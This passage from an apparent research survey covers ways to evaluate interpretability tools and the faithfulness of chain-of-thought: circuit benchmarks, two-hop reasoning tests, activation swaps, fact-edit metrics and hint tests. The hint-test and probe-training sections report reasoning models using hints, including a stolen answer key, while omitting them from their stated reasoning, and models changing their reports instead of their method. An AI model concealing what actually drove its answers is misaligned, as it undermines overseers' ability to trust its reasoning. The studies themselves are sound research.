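A different solution is to use circuits that an agent is unlikely to remember. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They used the programs that 84 InterpBench models implement to label the role of all 163 components in the models' circuits. They left out the indirect-object models because an agent might have memorised that circuit. In the fraction program described earlier, for example, the MLP layer that marks each "x" is labelled an "indicator", and the head that averages the marks is labelled an "aggregator".

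The researchers' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervention, with up to three attempts. They ran it with four language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right label most often, for 79 per cent of components. Always choosing the most common of the five labels would have scored 44 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at describing the whole task, with 83 per cent correct. Describing individual components in writing was harder, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1.

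The models were weakest at testing hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the most sound experiments, but only 52 per cent of its code runs succeeded. Claude's code runs succeeded 93 per cent of the time, but its experiments were less likely to test the whole hypothesis.

Some of the agents' success depends little on looking inside the networks. The agents also receive examples of each model's inputs and outputs, which may be enough to guess the task. On 31 of the tasks, Anthropic's general-purpose agent Claude Code described the task as accurately as HyVE, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage from HyVE, the share of tasks described correctly fell only from 63 to 60 per cent with GPT-5.4, but from 75 to 65 per cent with Claude. A black-box baseline that used only the examples would show how much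 the agents learn from the circuits.

Scores on these small models may also not predict scores on larger ones. The researchers applied HyVE to a published circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and human raters compared its explanations with roles that the researchers had established by intervention. Claude was right about eight of the ten components and partly right about the other two. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the small models, was right about one and wrong about seven. It often described a component as causing the answer because the component's activations correlated with the answer, which is the same confusion between correlation and cause that affects probes. Ten components are too few to rank the models reliably.

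### When the worse circuit scores higher

Scoring circuits by faithfulness assumes that the score can recognise the better of two circuits. Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit might do better just by keeping more of the model. They used two measures:

F = −(average KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's)

Q = share of answers on which the circuit and the model agree

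F is the faithfulness score, and its best possible value is 0. Q comes from a separate set of prompts. On Greater-Than, the task of comparing years, Q is instead the share of answers in which the second year is later than the first.

F misranks a pair of circuits, B and W, when B has the higher Q but W has the higher F. Suppose B agrees with the model on 95 per cent of answers and W on 90 per cent, while F is −0.3 for B and −0.2 for W. A researcher who trusted F would choose W and lose 5 percentage points of agreement.

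The researchers began with ten InterpBench circuits and published circuits for four tasks: choosing a name, comparing years, completing acronyms and completing documentation for Python code. They made rival circuits by swapping some of a circuit's parts, from a single part up to 75 per cent of them, for the same number of parts from outside it. When they used activations from other prompts as the replacements, F misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of the pairs of rivals on the four published tasks.

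The choice of replacement can greatly affect the misranking rate. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4 per cent when activations were replaced with those from other prompts to 53.4 per cent when they were replaced with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q about 25 points lower on average.

Misranking also occurred among circuits found by ordinary discovery methods. The table gives the misranking rates for pairs of circuits found by the same method on the four published tasks.

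| Discovery method | Misranked, other prompts | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros | Average loss in Q, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

The rates of 13.2 to 24.4 per cent in the first column are less serious than they sound, because the losses are mostly small. Each Q is calculated from 100 prompts with three sets of replacements, so for a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 1 point is three answers out of 300. The researchers calculated F on different prompts, and some nearly equal circuits probably swapped order by chance. The larger losses are harder to dismiss. Among the edited circuits for the published tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings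 with activations from other prompts led to losses of at least 5 points.

#### Why the score can go wrong

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. To isolate a circuit, researchers replace the signals from everything outside it, but the components they keep still receive some of the replaced signals. Suppose a head works properly only when an outside component supplies it with a steady value of 2. If the replacement changes that value to 0, the head may fail even though it is part of the real mechanism. A rival that does not depend on the outside value will then look better.

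They tested this on 100 misranked pairs, chosen because the reversal appeared on both sets of prompts and caused a loss of at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they restored up to 50 random selections of the model's original signals from outside the circuits, leaving both circuits unchanged. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of signals was enough.

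This is strong evidence that the replaced signals contributed to these reversals, but weaker evidence that they are the main cause of misranking in general. With so many attempts, some selections might reverse a ranking for unrelated reasons. Trying the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily that happens. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new way of scoring circuits, because restored signals may give a circuit information that it could not have computed itself.

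Every measurement of Q used activations from other prompts as the replacements, so context distortion can affect Q too. This also favors the version of F that uses the same kind of replacement. If the measurements had used zeros instead, the zero version of F might have looked much better.

Q also tests only behaviour, and a circuit can give the same answers as the model by a different mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. The InterpBench models help with this problem because their circuits are known independently of Q. In one of them, F with zeros misranked 71.7 per cent of the pairs containing the known circuit and an edited one, with an average loss of 61 points.

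The same measurements show that some published circuits match their models much more closely than others. The names circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 99 per cent of answers and the acronym circuit on 87.67 per cent. The circuit for Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34 per cent, and the circuits that ACDC and edgewise subnetwork probing found for that task did slightly better on average. The replacement signals may account for some of the shortfall. Even so, if a benchmark used the published documentation circuit as its answer key, a method could score lower for finding a better circuit.

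## Two-hop questions whose middle step is known

Ordinary facts are easier to establish than circuits, and some evaluators use them as reference answers. They ask a two-hop question, which combines two facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson was born in 1984, and the United States hosted that year's Games. Researchers call the unstated middle answer, 1984, the bridge entity. If a model answers by recalling one fact and then the other, an interpretability tool should find 1984 in its activations, and a faithful written explanation should mention it.

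However, a model can answer "United States" without working out the year. A tool that finds no trace of 1984 would then be correct, even though its result doesn't match the answer key.

### Shortcuts past the bridge entity

This problem is older than large language models. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) examined HotpotQA, whose 113,000 questions were each supposed to require two Wikipedia articles. One question asks what title the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992. A model is meant to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then find his title. But only one of the supplied articles mentions such a vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer by matching keywords.

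Jiang and Bansal sampled 50 bridge questions and found that 26 had a shortcut like this. When they added decoy articles that matched the keywords but gave a false answer about something else, a strong model's score fell from 42 to 27 per cent. Training the model on similar decoys raised its score with decoys present to only 38 per cent.

HotpotQA supplies the facts with the question, so anyone can spot the shortcut by reading the articles. When a model answers from memory, the shortcuts come from its training data and are of two main types.

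In the subject–answer shortcut, the model associates the subject of the question directly with the answer. Johansson is American, so many documents mention both her and the United States, and the model may give that answer without using any information about the Olympics. In the relation–answer shortcut, the model associates the relation with a likely answer. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is the best guess whoever the question is about. Both shortcuts lead to the correct answer to the Johansson question, so a correct answer is very weak evidence that the model used 1984.

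### How SOCRATES removes the shortcuts

SOCRATES, a 2024 dataset, is meant to include only questions that neither shortcut can answer. It uses relations chosen to make a direct connection between subject and answer unlikely. It also excludes questions whose subject and answer appear together in any of 4.8 billion searched documents. This step would remove the Johansson question. A web search provided a further check, since models also train on text outside those documents.

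The designers also excluded questions that models could guess. If a model answers "the United States" when asked only where the Summer Olympics took place, the same answer to the full question isn't evidence that it worked out the year.

The finished dataset has 7,232 questions covering 17 types of relation. In a comparison set, 85 per cent of the questions were open to shortcuts.

The main measure is latent composability. Among the questions for which a model can supply both single facts, it is the share that the model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. Leaving out the other questions separates failing to combine facts from lacking them. If a model can supply both facts for 500 questions and answers 100 of those correctly without written reasoning, its latent composability is 20 per cent.

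The best models of 2024 reached about 80 per cent when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5 to 6 per cent when it was a year. A model could correctly state when someone was born and what happened that year, yet almost never combine the two facts. Only the successes give good reason to expect a bridge entity, so at 5 per cent, 1,000 questions with a year as the bridge entity would yield 50 cases usable for scoring a tool.

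### Invented facts

The filter cannot rule out that a model saw the subject and answer together, because AI companies keep most of their training data private. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoided this problem by using invented facts.

They invented 693 people, each with a spouse and a birthplace for the spouse. For instance, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the two facts separately, in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the people, they also trained the models to say where the person's spouse was born, so that the models could learn the general skill. They then tested the models on the same question about the other 243.

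The models had learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when allowed to write out their reasoning, but all four did no better than chance when they were not.

Llama 3 8B did better when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as successful two-hop reasoning, but suggest that seeing the facts together lets the model learn a direct link from the first person to the city. If so, the model used a subject–answer shortcut. The result therefore supports the decision to drop SOCRATES questions whose subject and answer share a document.

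The more convincing success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked it questions such as who created her favourite language. No document from the model's original training could have linked this woman to Scala's creator. Over 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, so a model that always combined what it knew would have scored about 64 per cent. It also gave the correct answers clearly higher probability than randomly chosen ones, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

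If the researchers had stopped after the first experiment, they might have concluded that these models cannot combine facts at all without writing out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial tests can produce false failures, just as natural questions can produce false successes.

### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

One possible reason for the failures is that a transformer's layers run in sequence. To answer the Johansson question, the model has to work out the birth year, 1984, before it reaches the layers that store Olympic hosts. If it works out the year later, those layers can't use it to look up the host.

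*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes earlier work by Biran and colleagues that supports this explanation. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66 per cent of a model's wrong answers.

The order in which the layers store the two facts doesn't fully explain the failures. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed to combine two invented facts. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly across layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so a model with no other problem should get about half the questions right.

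Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on facts about meaningless symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop questions. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions even when the first fact had never appeared in one, but it stayed near chance when the second fact had never appeared in one.

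Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn during training. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers must use it to look up the second fact. If the model saw that fact only on its own, the upper layers had no training in looking it up.

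To test the explanation, the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on those facts, presented as activations instead of words. Performance improved substantially on the questions the model had been failing. A looped network, which sends its activations through the same layers a second time, handled every type of two-hop question.

This may also explain the contrast Balesni and colleagues found. Their models had seen the invented second facts only in isolation, whereas a real fact, such as who created Scala, has probably come up in many contexts during training. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

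### Two-hop questions in newer models

The figures for 2024 models are out of date. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested newer models on facts they already knew. In one question, the model must name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. That number is 37, so the model needs the winner for 1937.

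Greenblatt did not filter the questions against training documents, but few documents are likely to connect rubidium with that winner. The question templates also had enough possible answers that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. Models had to answer immediately. In some tests, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The filler contains no useful information but gives the model more positions at which to compute before it answers.

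| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The older GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions right. All the models were at or near chance on four hops. The results for Gemini are less certain because users cannot turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt marked any answer that included reasoning as wrong, but still estimated a little under a 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the scores. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 per cent on a set of better-known facts.

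OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to go further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 new questions and compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One series starts from a city whose airport is named after an inventor and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each version of the question identifies the city less directly than the last.

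| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops and Sol two or three. These are rough estimates from an informal test with 20 to 50 attempts at each question. Most surnames have four to ten letters, so a guess has a fair chance of being right, and Astra's 20 per cent on the longest version could be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for its results on the second and third versions, especially since Sol almost never got those right.

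Astra is a looped transformer, and Subramani suspects looping explains much of the improvement. OpenAI instead attributes it to the model being more intelligent in general. Zhang and colleagues' results make looping a plausible cause, but their networks were tiny. A proper test would compare two large models that differ only in whether they loop.

Smaller models can still fail on much easier questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, then gave them all the facts in the prompt. The prompt listed three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The models had to give the birth year of one of the other three. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and only the largest transformers did better, at about 50 per cent. Most of that advantage disappeared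 when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Greenblatt ran a similar test with tables of every necessary fact in the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved two-hop and three-hop problems perfectly when the prompt repeated them.

Evaluators therefore have to measure whether each model can answer two-hop questions before using them to score a tool.

### Swapping the bridge entity

Even when no shortcut is available, finding the bridge entity in a model's activations does not prove that the model used it. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Often, when the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were still readable from its activations but their sum was not, so the model had recalled the right numbers but failed to add them.

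The causal check is to replace the model's representation of the bridge entity and see whether the answer changes to match. If a model uses 1984 to answer the Johansson question, replacing it with 1988 should change the answer to South Korea. If the model still answers "United States", either it took a shortcut or the swap missed part of the year's representation.

The experiment in which Claude's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento was a check of this kind. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that Claude used both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut on that question. An explanation that mentioned only Texas would therefore be incomplete.

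A successful swap shows that the two-step route can change the answer, but not how much that route contributed to the original answer. Researchers choose how strongly to inject the replacement, and a strong enough injection may outweigh the shortcut. Some of the swaps with places other than US states needed a stronger injection. The published examples are also selected successes, since Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

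#### One swap, several questions

A swap can also mislead if the copied activations contain the answer as well as the bridge entity. If activations copied from a question about 1988 already contain "South Korea", the model may output it without looking anything up.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test that largely rules out the possibility that the swap carries the answer itself. Researchers asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and made exactly the same swap from France to China each time. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. A swap that carried one of those answers could not have produced the other three. In another test, Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6, though neither word appeared in the question.

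The swaps rely on the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents as a refinement of the logit lens. The Jacobian lens first converts a middle layer's activations into the form that the final layer uses, then applies the model's output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the activation at one position in a middle layer. J is a table of numbers recording how a small change in h affects the final layer, at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The norm step rescales the result, W turns it into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

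The lens also gives each word its own direction in the activations. To make a swap, the researchers measure how strongly an activation points in the "spider" and "ant" directions and exchange the two values. Values of 5 and 1 become 1 and 5, and the rest of the activation stays the same. The basic lens covers only single-token words, which excludes many names, but the paper describes extensions for longer phrases.

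Anthropic also removed the most active of these word patterns from Claude's activations throughout the text. Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in multiple steps. This suggests that multi-step reasoning depends on such patterns. Because the experiment removed many patterns at once, it cannot show whether a particular answer required a particular bridge entity.

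#### Checks in other models

Zhang and colleagues tried the opposite kind of swap, in which the answer should stay the same. For the Johansson question, this would mean replacing the model's representation of 1984 with one taken from a fact about someone else born that year. If the model represents 1984 the same way regardless of the source fact, it should still answer "United States". Early in training, these swaps usually made the answer wrong, but the model kept the correct answer more often as it got better at new two-hop questions. Replacing the representation with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was not just ignoring that position.

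*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gives evidence about where a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, finds the bridge entity. The model was given pairs such as Lausanne and Bern and had to infer that the second place was the capital of the first one's country. A very small set of attention heads was responsible for identifying the unstated country.

Brauer and colleagues' swaps had weaker effects. They asked DeepSeek V3 to add a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death, with 100 dots of filler before the answer. They then replaced the activations at the dots with those from a question that used a different fact but the same number. The second question's answer rose from 96th to 11th on average in the model's ranking of possible outputs, but the model gave that answer only 13 per cent of the time. Because both questions added the same number, the transplanted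 activations may have contained the finished sum as well as the fact. The test therefore shows that the model uses what it computes at the dots, but shows less clearly that it uses the intermediate fact.

#### Reading the answer from the question

Evaluators who score a tool on finding bridge entities also need to rule out that it infers them from the question. Anyone who reads the Johansson question can come up with 1984 without looking inside a model. Questions based on a model's mistakes would help expose tools that do this. If a model has wrongly learned that Johansson was born in 1985, a faithful tool should report 1985, while one that infers the year from the question will report 1984.

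Brauer and colleagues' tool uses only activations. It applies the logit lens at the filler positions, subtracts the average result over many questions and gives the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a language model, which picks out the likely intermediate values. On four types of task, including two-hop questions such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, it recovered between 82 and 94 per cent of the intermediate values. Tests with the true values deleted from the list indicated that the language model had been finding them there, not guessing them from the type of task.

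## Written reasoning compared with a known reason

When a model writes out its reasoning, readers can find the intermediate steps in the text without a special tool. A model answering the Olympics question may write that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted that year's Games. It may still have reached the answer by a shortcut instead of through those steps.

Researchers have proposed many metrics for the faithfulness of written reasoning, but *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that all of them are only proxies without a ground truth for the model's underlying reasoning. The metrics can also conflict. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) found that training a model to improve on one metric did not always improve its scores on similar ones. To find out which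 metrics work, researchers need explanations they already know are faithful or unfaithful.

### Editing a fact to change the reason

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit what a model believes to create explanations whose faithfulness is known. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they give one copy of a model the false fact that she is a researcher, and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is a faithful explanation and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" is not, so a good faithfulness metric should score the researcher explanation higher.

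A metric gets 1 point for each pair it ranks correctly, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a wrong ranking. Its average is called its diagnosticity, and random scores would average 0.5. There are four tasks:

- Fact-checking uses yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogy asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". Both copies have the fact that Paris is a city in France, but one has Lyon as the capital, so an explanation based on capitals is unfaithful to that copy.
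- Object counting asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2, and it is still 2 for a copy that counts the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture.
- Multi-hop reasoning asks, for example, whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. One copy has the fact that Baldwin has three children and the other that he has four, but Eastwood has seven in both.

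The explanations in the main tests are synthetic, because a model's own explanation might not mention the edited fact.

Four of the metrics come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which altered a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Adding Mistakes inserts an error, and Filler Tokens replaces the text with dots. In all three, the reasoning scores as more faithful when the probability of the answer falls further. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, and a fall in probability lowers the score. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer.

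The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B, then Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early Answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
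| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

Filler Tokens was the most reliable metric overall and the only one to do significantly better than chance on every task with both models. This result depends on measuring the change in probability. When Zaman and Srivastava counted only whether Qwen's answer changed, the metric's diagnosticity on fact-checking fell from 0.83 to 0.50.

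Filler Tokens may score well partly because of how the test is designed. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.96 after the faithful explanation, 0.90 after the unfaithful one and 0.60 after the dots. The scores are the differences, 0.36 and 0.30. If the same dots replace both explanations, the 0.60 cancels out, and the explanation that leaves the model more confident gets the higher score. This would explain why Qwen's diagnosticity on fact-checking was 0.948 for dots, stars, dashes and dollar signs alike when a single set of symbols replaced the whole explanation. A model may be less confident after an explanation that contradicts its edited fact, even if it would have given the same answer without any explanation.

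### Whether the edit guarantees the reason

The main results use in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A model told that Rihanna is a researcher may answer no for some other reason. The new fact also doesn't logically require that answer, because researchers can be singers.

Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by testing whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to each model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogy task, probably because the models had already learned the real capitals. The researchers call the analogy results unreliable. Even a successful check shows only that the model learned the fact, not that it used the fact to answer.

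They also tried MEMIT, a method that edits facts by changing the model's weights. With MEMIT, Filler Tokens scored 0.50 for Qwen on both fact-checking and object counting, no better than chance. The edits succeeded much less often on fact-checking, which could explain the score there. On object counting, though, they worked better than in-context edits, and the score was still at chance. The researchers conclude that the choice of editing method makes little difference overall, but this failure isn't visible in their averages.

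Filler Tokens also scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks when Qwen wrote the explanations itself, and Paraphrasing did best. One reason is that Qwen's explanations often left out the edited facts on two of the tasks. But a model's own explanations are the ones people want to evaluate. Using a larger model did not consistently raise the scores either. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, the Filler Tokens score rose from 0.66 to 0.90 on object counting but fell from 0.93 to 0.22 on analogy.

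The results therefore support Filler Tokens only for synthetic explanations of facts supplied in the prompt. Sun similarly criticizes other tests of faithfulness metrics because their ground truth depends on particular tasks and constructions.

### Hint tests

Hint tests use a known influence instead of an edited fact. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

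A model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only hints that point to wrong answers and only questions the model got right without the hint. The questions are open-ended, so a random guess is unlikely to match the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, with a rate of 79.4 per cent when the hint came from a stolen answer key and 35.5 per cent when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

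These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A keyword search, with a panel of three other models for unclear cases, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. For the professor hint, Sonnet's judgements gave 53.9 per cent and the keyword search and panel gave 97.3 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test but 39 per cent in an earlier study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

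The result also depends on which text the judge reads. Another keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so a judge who read only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

#### What a missing hint shows

A well-designed hint test establishes that the hint affected the answer, but not whether the rest of the reasoning is faithful. The reasoning could correctly cite the professor's influence and then give three other reasons that had no effect on the choice of C.

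Reasoning that leaves out the hint is harder to interpret. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In one experiment, they took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that did not mention the hint, and gave it back to the model with the original question and no hint. With the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models they tested, so the reasoning had carried part of the hint's influence.

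This shows that the model did not just add the text after settling on its answer. But an argument for C will tend to make a model choose C even if the model wrote the argument only because a professor had recommended C. A reader would still not know why the argument favoured C.

The same paper reports that models are more likely to mention the hint at least once if they have more attempts. Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts on nearly 90 per cent of questions. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that the written reasoning is incomplete, partly because extra attempts made little difference for two other types of hint. However, a model that mentioned the hint in just 13 per cent of attempts would also mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89 per cent of the time, and someone who read a single answer from that model would usually see no mention of the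 hint.

A model could also pass a hint test by claiming to rely on every hint it sees. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, count false claims of this kind as errors. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. The score is

score = √(share of influenced answers identified × share of uninfluenced answers identified)

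If the second model identifies 64 per cent of the influenced answers and 81 per cent of the uninfluenced ones, the score is √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. If the reasoning always cites the hint as a reason, and the second model therefore labels every answer as influenced, the score is zero. Training on this kind of prediction raised the score of gpt-oss-120b by about 35 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over to hints against an answer.

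### Checking the reasoning with probes

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compare written reasoning with what probes find in the activations. For each of three tasks, they define a "gold strategy", then check whether the text shows the strategy and whether a probe detects it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Gold strategy | Sign of it in the text | What the probe learns from | Agreement score |
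|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | Use the bridge entity | The text names the entity | Answers to single-fact questions | 0.448–0.511 |
| Hints | Rely on the hint | A language model finds signs that the model was aware of the hint | Whether the hint clearly raised the probability of its answer | 0.574–0.595 |
| Two-digit multiplication | Add the two partial products | The written sum is correct | Whether the sum follows an altered partial product | 0.587–0.759 |

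The agreement score uses the probe's result as the reference answer. It averages two F1 scores, one for cases where the probe detects the strategy and one for cases where it does not. On the two-hop questions, both Gemma's text and the probe showed the strategy in 16.4 per cent of cases, and neither did in 29.3 per cent. In the other 54.3 per cent, the text named a bridge entity, sometimes the wrong one, that the probe did not detect. The F1 scores are 0.377 and 0.519, which average 0.448.

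The probe's failure to find the entity is weak evidence for Hong and colleagues' suggestion that the model took a shortcut in those 54.3 per cent of cases. The probe covers only the activations for the subject's name, in the question and in the first step of the reasoning. The model may have come up with the entity's name elsewhere, and once it had written the name, it could use it for the second step.

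The multiplication test has a better basis because it checks whether changing a written step changes the answer. To multiply 62 by 79, a model writes the partial products 558 and 4,340, then adds them to get 4,898. If the researchers change 558 to 561, a model that adds the numbers should write 4,901, while one that has recalled the answer should still write 4,898. The researchers use these interventions to label the probe's training data. By this measure, Qwen wrote a correct sum without adding the partial products in 23.6 per cent of cases.

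The text side of the comparison is less reliable. In 26.2 per cent of cases, the probe indicated that Llama had added the partial products, but the written sum was wrong. These cases are scored as unfaithful, although a model that says it added two numbers, and did add them, has described its method accurately even if it got the sum wrong.

A similar problem affects the hint task. When Qwen wrote a longer chain of thought before answering, its agreement score fell from 0.586 to 0.352, mainly because the reasoning often discussed hints that had no effect according to the probe. The judge counted any sign that the model was aware of the hint, even if the model rejected it. A model could therefore lose marks for an honest account such as "you suggested D, but that is wrong".

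#### One explanation checked against another

A probe's output is itself an explanation of the model, so a disagreement with the text could come from an error in either, and agreement could mean that both are wrong. The probes matched their own labels on 83 to 91 per cent of new cases. A probe with 85 per cent accuracy would therefore disagree with even perfectly faithful reasoning in 15 per cent of cases.

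For hints and multiplication, the probe approximates the result of an intervention, so researchers could avoid the probe's errors by using the intervention itself as the reference answer. Hong and colleagues compared the hint probe with a simple check of whether the model had switched to the hinted answer, and the two agreed in 93 to 96 per cent of cases. They acknowledge that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because the probe was trained on the same kind of behaviour. This circularity is worst for two-hop questions, where no intervention establishes whether the model used the bridge entity to reach its answer.

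The researchers also trained the models to make their text agree with the probes, and the best training method for each model and task raised the agreement score by an average of 25.5 per cent. To check that the models had not merely learned to satisfy the probe, the researchers altered the partial products again. In the multiplication cases that had moved towards agreement, this changed the output 72 per cent of the time, up from 29 per cent before training. This is good evidence that the models had started to use the steps they wrote. On the other two tasks, similar interventions had about the same effect before and after training, which suggests that the models there had mostly changed what they reported.

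### Human and model judges

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, regard a model's internal reasoning as unobservable, so they rely on expert labels instead. Two experts read more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four language models and labelled each one faithful or unfaithful, looking for visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided use of evidence. The experts' final agreement was high, but they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

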